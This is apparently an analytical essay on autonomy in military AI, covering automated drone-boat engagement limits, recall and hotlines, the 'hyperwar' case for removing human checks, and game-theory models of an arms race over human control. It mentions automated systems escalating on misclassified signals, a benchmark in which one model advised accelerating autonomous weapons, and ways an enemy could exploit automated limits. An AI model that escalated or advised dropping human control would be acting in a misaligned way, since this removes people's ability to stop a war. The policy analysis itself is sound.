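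On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported American missile launches. A siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). Petrov correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He later said that five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike. A rule that passed on every high-confidence warning would have excluded that reasoning.

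Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the decision would still have been up to others, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. His one good decision is little reason to expect the next officer to do as well. Automation bias might make an officer less likely to doubt an AI system, and developers would have to train that system mostly on simulated attacks because there are no real ones.

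*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. This seems right, since the main reason to automate a launch is fear of losing the chance to launch. If so, software that helps one country find another's submarines and mobile launchers could push the second country towards faster and more dangerous procedures. Leaders have a strong reason to resist this pressure, however, because automation takes away their control over whether a nuclear war begins.

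### Limits that machines carry with them

A cap on automatic replies works when links are down, because each boat can count its own shots. If South had allowed one missile instead of four in reply to the loss of a drone, the northern boat might well have shot that missile down and the exchange might have ended there. A cap on range could keep the fighting away from the coast and from crewed ships. An enemy could exploit both caps by sacrificing cheap drones until the boats had used up their replies, or by attacking from just outside the permitted range. Caps should therefore cover attacks on launchers and leave the boats free to shoot at incoming missiles.

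Expiry times also work without a link, but an enemy can wait for them or jam until they pass, as in the strait. They are also too slow for this kind of exchange. The replies at sea came 50 seconds apart, so authority that lasted 20 minutes would allow 24 of them. It would be better if a boat's authority to attack a launcher lapsed after one reply, until a person renewed it. A boat that had lost contact could then reply at most once, which would reduce the risk of escalation but put the boat in more danger.

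Armed forces can also prefer acts they can undo. An automated boat that detects a possible attack might turn away, jam a missile's seeker or block another vessel's path before firing. If there is no attack, these acts do little harm. But an enemy who knows the boat will respond mildly at first can go a little further each day, and some reversible acts look like the start of an attack. Jamming an early-warning radar does no lasting damage, but the country that owns it may think missiles are coming.

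Separating crewed ships from automated ones would have kept the southern sailors alive and given both governments a better chance to stop. But RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, so separating them could weaken deterrence. Crewed ships deter attacks partly because attacking them would kill people.

### Calling the machines back

A recall signal needs a working communications link, the thing a force in combat is most likely to lose. Recall is a particularly weak safeguard underwater. Limited communications rule out immediate changes to the tasks of large underwater drones, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. A recall signal also cannot stop a missile that has no means of receiving it.

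The alternative is to make the machine stop unless a human tells it to continue. American nuclear bombers followed this principle in the Cold War. When sent up on a warning, they flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a lost link would prevent an attack rather than cause an unwanted one. Drone boats could likewise lose their authority to attack launchers unless they received a new signal every minute. Jamming would then stop them from attacking, so the rule is better suited to a tense peace, when failing to fire back does little harm, than to the middle of an invasion.

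### Talking to the other side

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. A hotline could not have stopped what happened in the first two minutes at sea, but it could stop what came next if the machines' own limits had contained the damage until someone used the line. Because the line runs between capitals, it may still work when the links to the boats do not, but a leader who promises to stop still has to get that order to the boats.

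The harder problem is getting the other side to believe the explanation. North would say that its radar had made a mistake, but it would say the same if it were stalling. Sharing the radar recording would help, though it could reveal how well the radar works. The other side may also refuse to talk. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A hotline is more useful if officers have practised using it for minor incidents.

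Governments could also agree in advance on how uncrewed craft should behave when they meet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, through which countries would share information about such systems. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a wargame about the South China Sea in which experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China did not. Tom Shugart, who convened the wargame, said the United States would give up little by doing this, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. An enemy could learn from public rules how close it could safely come, but the rules would also make an innocent approach less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

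China raised similar concerns in a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, urging major powers to avoid military uses of AI that could cause strategic miscalculation or escalate conflicts, and to keep weapons under human control. A diplomatic paper is weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would configure their automated systems in a crisis, and Breaking Defense notes that Chinese doctrine stresses the advantage of striking first.

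The clearest agreement so far concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use them. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have made some such commitment. These promises are hard to check because an inspector cannot tell from a missile silo what software is used in launch decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

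A promise of human control also doesn't specify who has control when communication links fail. It could be military commanders, as under Eisenhower, or the officers who would have received launch authority through Perimeter. The promise doesn't cover conventional exchanges like the one between North and South either, and such an exchange could leave a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons based on a false account of who fired first.

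## Whether the side that keeps humans in the decision loses

Caps on automatic replies, expiry times and human checks all slow a force somewhat. A government will accept them only if it believes it can still win under these limits, and some military writers have argued since 2017 that it can't.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain gave the old word "hyperwar" its present meaning in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They defined it as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of decisions on their own. They expected tactical decisions to take fractions of a second, giving the more autonomous side the decisive edge.

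They make the case with two stories about an American destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, a drone swarm cripples the ship within minutes and the captain orders the crew to abandon it. In the second, set in May 2027, the ship has autonomous defences and survives, and its captain concludes that human decisions nearly lost the ship. But in the first story, a cyberattack had already compromised the ship's sensors and locked its defences, so faster decisions alone would not have saved it. In the second, the captain launches the defensive drones himself, using authority he received in advance because of the raised threat.

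Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that "certain" thinkers in the Chinese military expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thought could no longer keep up with combat. Kania judged that the Chinese military valued cooperation between people and machines but might be less reluctant to take humans out of the loop to gain an advantage.

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, links the two ideas in *Hyperwar*. Rodriguez, who interviewed him in October 2025, reports that he expects the demand for speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but over decades.

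### Lacey's argument

In an August 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal, James Lacey predicts that any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. His argument depends on four premises.

1. Machines will soon be able to direct a war at least as well as people. Lacey expects artificial general intelligence by 2035 at the latest. If it is delayed, he thinks a version specialised for war will still arrive, because American exercises, tests and simulations produce so much training data.
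2. Once both sides have such machines, nobody will be able to follow the fighting. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, will fight alongside millions of software agents.
3. Any pause for a person helps the enemy. The machines will also learn as they fight, and may be ten times better by the end of the first day, so a small early lead could grow.
4. The first battles will be decisive, and will end before anyone can learn from experience.

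If all four are true, human supervision is hard to defend, because supervisors add nothing unless they intervene, and intervening slows the force when delay is most harmful.

Lacey makes three large concessions. Humans must still make the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. AI may prove brittle and collapse when it meets something outside its training data. And soldiers may still have to take and hold ground, because the loser may refuse to give up or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins.

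It would be hard to reserve the decision to start a war for humans, because Lacey also wants machines to defend themselves without permission if the enemy attacks. The northern boat in the earlier example fired at a radar echo that it had misclassified as an attack.

Lacey's evidence also comes from a slower kind of war. He says Maven made targeting five times as fast and a language model made it ten times faster again, which made the bombing campaign in Iran possible. The campaign is good evidence that software can speed up a staff, but people still approved the strikes, so it did not test a force that had removed them from the decision.

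### Scale AI's position

The essay calls Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) the only major paper that comes close to grasping the scale of the change. In it, the company says that commanders should move from "in the loop", where they delay action, to "on the loop", and that machines that lose all contact will have to work "off the loop".

Lacey leaves out that Scale AI expects attacks on individuals, fighting in cities and actions that could escalate a war to need a direct human decision, "even at some cost in tempo". *Agentic Warfare*, a Scale AI policy brief from June 2026, would write such distinctions into doctrine, with more human judgement and legal checking for lethal or politically sensitive acts. Another Scale AI brief from June calls for people to stay in or on the loop permanently, to verify accuracy and handle unusual cases.

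The company sells planning and alerting software to the armed forces, and its January paper urges the Pentagon to turn prototypes of such systems into funded programmes. Two of its executives disclosed their commercial interest when they co-wrote an article on "agentic warfare" for War on the Rocks. The idea that everything must speed up while commanders stay in charge suits a company that sells to commanders, though that does not make it wrong.

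### When speed decides a battle

Even if the machines become as capable as Lacey expects, faster decisions matter only when deciding takes up much of the total time needed to strike. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to reach its target. If a machine decides in one second and a person in 60, their strikes arrive after 601 and 660 seconds, a difference of about 10%. If two boats are close enough that their missiles arrive in 40 seconds, the totals are 41 and 100 seconds, and the slower boat may sink before it fires.

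Sensors and concealment can matter more than decision speed. Suppose two armies are hunting each other's mobile missile launchers, and each has 100. The first army's software decides in a second, but its sensors find only 30 of the enemy's launchers. The second army takes five minutes because people check each target, but its better sensors find 60. Each army spots the launchers it finds as soon as they stop, and its missiles take ten minutes to arrive. If launchers stay in place for 20 minutes, the slower army hits 60 and the faster one 30. If they move every 12 minutes, the faster army still hits 30, but the slower one hits none because its missiles arrive 15 minutes after a launcher stops.

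Ammunition and distance also limit how fast the fighting can go. Lacey imagines a first wave of a few million drones and then a few million more. He says Ukraine makes eight million a year, so two waves of three million would use up nine months of its production. Once stocks run out, both sides have to wait for more, however fast their software is. Lacey thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions, but someone would still have to get them to the battle. Many small drones cannot fly far enough to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is roughly 130 km wide at its narrowest point. A propeller drone flying at 50 m/s would need about 43 minutes to cross there, which is enough time for a headquarters to make many decisions.

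*Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) sets a more modest aim than absolute speed. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who worked on Project Maven, wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank. He wants AI to give a force a "relative and temporal" advantage, meaning a lead over a particular enemy for as long as it is needed. Like Boyd, he believes a force can gain this lead by slowing the enemy down as well as by speeding up. He expects AI to be most effective when it helps people understand a situation before they act. That is consistent with the launcher example, in which better sensors helped more than faster decisions until the launchers began moving more often.

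Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, make a similar argument for the US National Defense University. They say that a decision is useful only if the understanding behind it has kept up with events. In their design, machines observe continuously and act at machine speed within limits set by humans, but a person still decides. They are writing about cognitive warfare, a contest over what people perceive and believe. An officer deciding how to answer a rumour usually has longer than a captain facing a missile, so their argument does not refute Lacey's claim about the fastest kinds of combat. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, also expects differences in decision-making, including its speed, to be decisive.

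### Whether the first battle decides the war

Sometimes the first battle does decide the war. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Israel won the war within six days. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was also a great initial success, but Japan lost the war. The United States, unlike Egypt, had the distance, time and factories to recover. An attempt to seize Taiwan before help arrived could be more like 1967, so Lacey's worry is reasonable for a war there.

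Production and adaptation matter more in a longer war. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 paper from the US Army War College, warns that American superiority will erode during extended operations if enemies produce weapons and countermeasures faster. Scale AI says Ukraine fielded new technology far faster than Russia could counter it, but the front lines ended up "essentially frozen in place". Ukraine's speed helped it hold off a stronger enemy but has not won the war.

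Software that learns during the battle would not remove these limits. It might find better tactics overnight, but it cannot extend the range of existing drones or learn much from attacks whose results no sensor recorded.

There may also be no winner. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical war in which an American and a Chinese AI destroy each other and make nearly all advanced technology unusable within hours. This scenario is as speculative as Lacey's, but it highlights his assumption that one side's machines will survive to win.

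### Delegating seconds and keeping hours

A force can apply different rules to different decisions. For example, a fleet can let software intercept missiles while people decide whether to bomb the port the missiles came from. Annett and Giordano accept more autonomy, with safeguards, in operations where time is short. Annett wants authority to move between people and machines as the tempo and the risk of escalation change.

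In a 2020 Pentagon trial that Scale AI describes, software watched camera feeds for intruders at military sites. It was at least as accurate as people in bright daylight and full darkness, but of limited use at dawn and dusk. The Pentagon's AI centre advised sites to halve the number of guards when the software worked well. At dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, the centre advised them to use a full guard and even turn the software off.

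Keeping humans in the decision is hardest when decisions take minutes each and arrive by the thousand. If a battle produces 1,000 decisions an hour and each takes a person two minutes, 34 people could barely keep up. They would also struggle to keep their choices consistent, whereas linked software could reassign every drone at once. Lacey's argument is strong here, even if the war lasts for months.

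Letting machines make only split-second decisions may not protect human control over the decisions that take hours, either. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and strategy, argued in 2022 that confining automation to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. In the exchange between North and South, the machines made only tactical decisions, but together those decisions brought two governments close to war. Johnson concludes that people become more important as AI spreads. A force that delegates split-second decisions therefore also has to limit what the machines may do, for example by capping automatic replies.

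### One flaw in ten thousand drones

Allen and Husain count it as an advantage that armed forces can copy a skilled machine's "brain" to other machines at once. But they would copy its flaws too. Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target in a battle. If their errors are independent, about 100 drones will do so in each battle. If they instead share one flaw, which each battle has a 1% chance of triggering, all 10,000 will attack the wrong targets in about one battle in 100, and none will in the others. The average is 100 drones per battle in both cases, but a country might not recover from the one bad battle. An enemy who discovers the trigger can make that battle much more likely.

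A flaw shared by all the drones does more damage in a fast attack because nobody has time to notice it. If the drones attacked in groups of 100, one minute apart, a supervisor could see the first group go wrong and stop the rest, but the full attack would take more than an hour and a half. That delay may be acceptable when attacking a supply depot, but not when defending against an incoming raid.

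Armed forces can also be too hasty in adopting AI before a war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May the department increased the number of approved suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. More suppliers make it less likely that every system shares a flaw, but they also give testers more models to examine. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will bypass a system if nobody has worked out how it fails, so models adopted in a rush can fail to provide the speed they were meant to add.

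Shanahan imagines a 2035 in which the United States loses a battle with China after rushing out untested AI, whose errors spread through its networks. But in the same scenario, officials keep delaying their reviews of autonomous weapons. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence, but Shanahan uses it to warn against both haste and excessive caution.

### The race as a game

Lacey's assumptions can be written as a game in which countries A and B must each decide whether to keep human checks or drop them. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

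| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping its checks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sides then drop their checks and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

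*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents the race for autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. When a user posing as a defence minister asked what to do, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons. The designers built the dilemma into the scenario, so the scenario is not evidence that real governments face one.

Now suppose that mistakes are so costly that a country gets only 2 from being the only one to drop its checks.

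| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A drops checks | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by keeping its checks if B keeps its own, but still does better by dropping them if B does. Either outcome is stable once both countries expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

A's best choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If p is the chance that B keeps its checks, A gets 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them, so it should keep them if p is more than one half. More generally, if mistakes reduce the 4 in the first table by e, mutual restraint is stable when e is greater than 1, and A should keep its checks when p is greater than 1/e. If e is 1.25, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will keep its checks, but if e is 4, more than 25% is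 enough.

The payoff of 1 for a country that is alone in keeping its checks essentially puts Lacey's claim into a number. A force may do better if it lets machines make the decisions that must be made in seconds and has humans make those that can take hours. If its payoff in the second game is 2.5, keeping its checks is the better choice whatever the other side does. The same is true if fights between two automated forces are so likely to get out of control that both sides get less than 1.

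### Which game is being played

Exercises could help show which payoffs are realistic. The same force, with the same software, would fight once with people able to approve or stop attacks and once without that human control. The exercises should include jamming, decoys, civilian traffic, limited ammunition and tactics the developers have never seen. Observers would count the losses from late decisions and from mistakes. Scale AI proposes comparing planning staffs that use AI agents with staffs that don't, but this would measure the value of the agents, not of the people supervising them.

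If the force without checks kept winning even after observers counted its mistakes, the prisoner's dilemma would look more realistic. The stag hunt would look more realistic if that force lost its lead when ammunition ran short or the enemy tried something new. Organisers would have to repeat the exercise as the software improved, because more reliable machines make fewer serious mistakes. Better AI may therefore push e below 1 and turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, which could make the race harder to stop.

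The other side's beliefs also matter. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the Chinese military's official newspaper for articles stating that human commanders keep final authority over operations that use AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Because the number of articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, their share of those articles increased only from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

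The newspaper mostly gives practical reasons. It argues that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes one article as saying that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment". SCMP describes a later warning that AI could reinforce commanders' prejudices by telling them what they want to hear. If Chinese leaders believe this, they expect delegation to harm them, which suggests the second game. But these official statements do not show how Chinese weapons are set up.

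Lim suspects that President Xi Jinping is relying on AI to make up for commanders he has removed. Only two of the seven seats on China's top military commission are still filled. Frightened officers may exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that uses their reports would repeat the errors. Targeting software that relies on sensors would be much less affected. Relying on AI may therefore hurt China much more at headquarters than in its weapons.

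### What verification could change

In the stag hunt, inspections only have to make each country confident enough that the other has kept its checks. In the prisoner's dilemma, they have to catch cheating soon enough to leave the cheat worse off. Suppose the payoffs measure each country's security for one year, and both countries get 3 a year while they keep their checks. A country that secretly drops its checks gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and does the same, after which both get 2. If discovery takes one year, the cheat's total falls behind what it would have got by keeping its checks after the second year. If discovery takes five years, the cheat stays ahead until the tenth. But a government that plans to attack within months may not care about losses that come years later.

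Inspectors would find hardware easier to check than software. Nobody can supervise a drone in flight if it has no receiver, and an inspector can discover that by taking one apart. Finding a receiver proves much less, because there may be nobody supervising the drone, and the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Observers at exercises could count how many drones each operator supervises, though a country could stage the exercise for them.

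Each side still has a reason to want such inspections, because in both tables a country that keeps its checks loses two points when its rival drops them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons, because machines without compassion could be more dangerous than the adversaries' people. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

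A government that is already losing may value mutual restraint at 1 instead of 3 if it expects restraint to end in its defeat. Proof that its rival has kept its checks would then give it no reason to do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite the assurances several countries have given.
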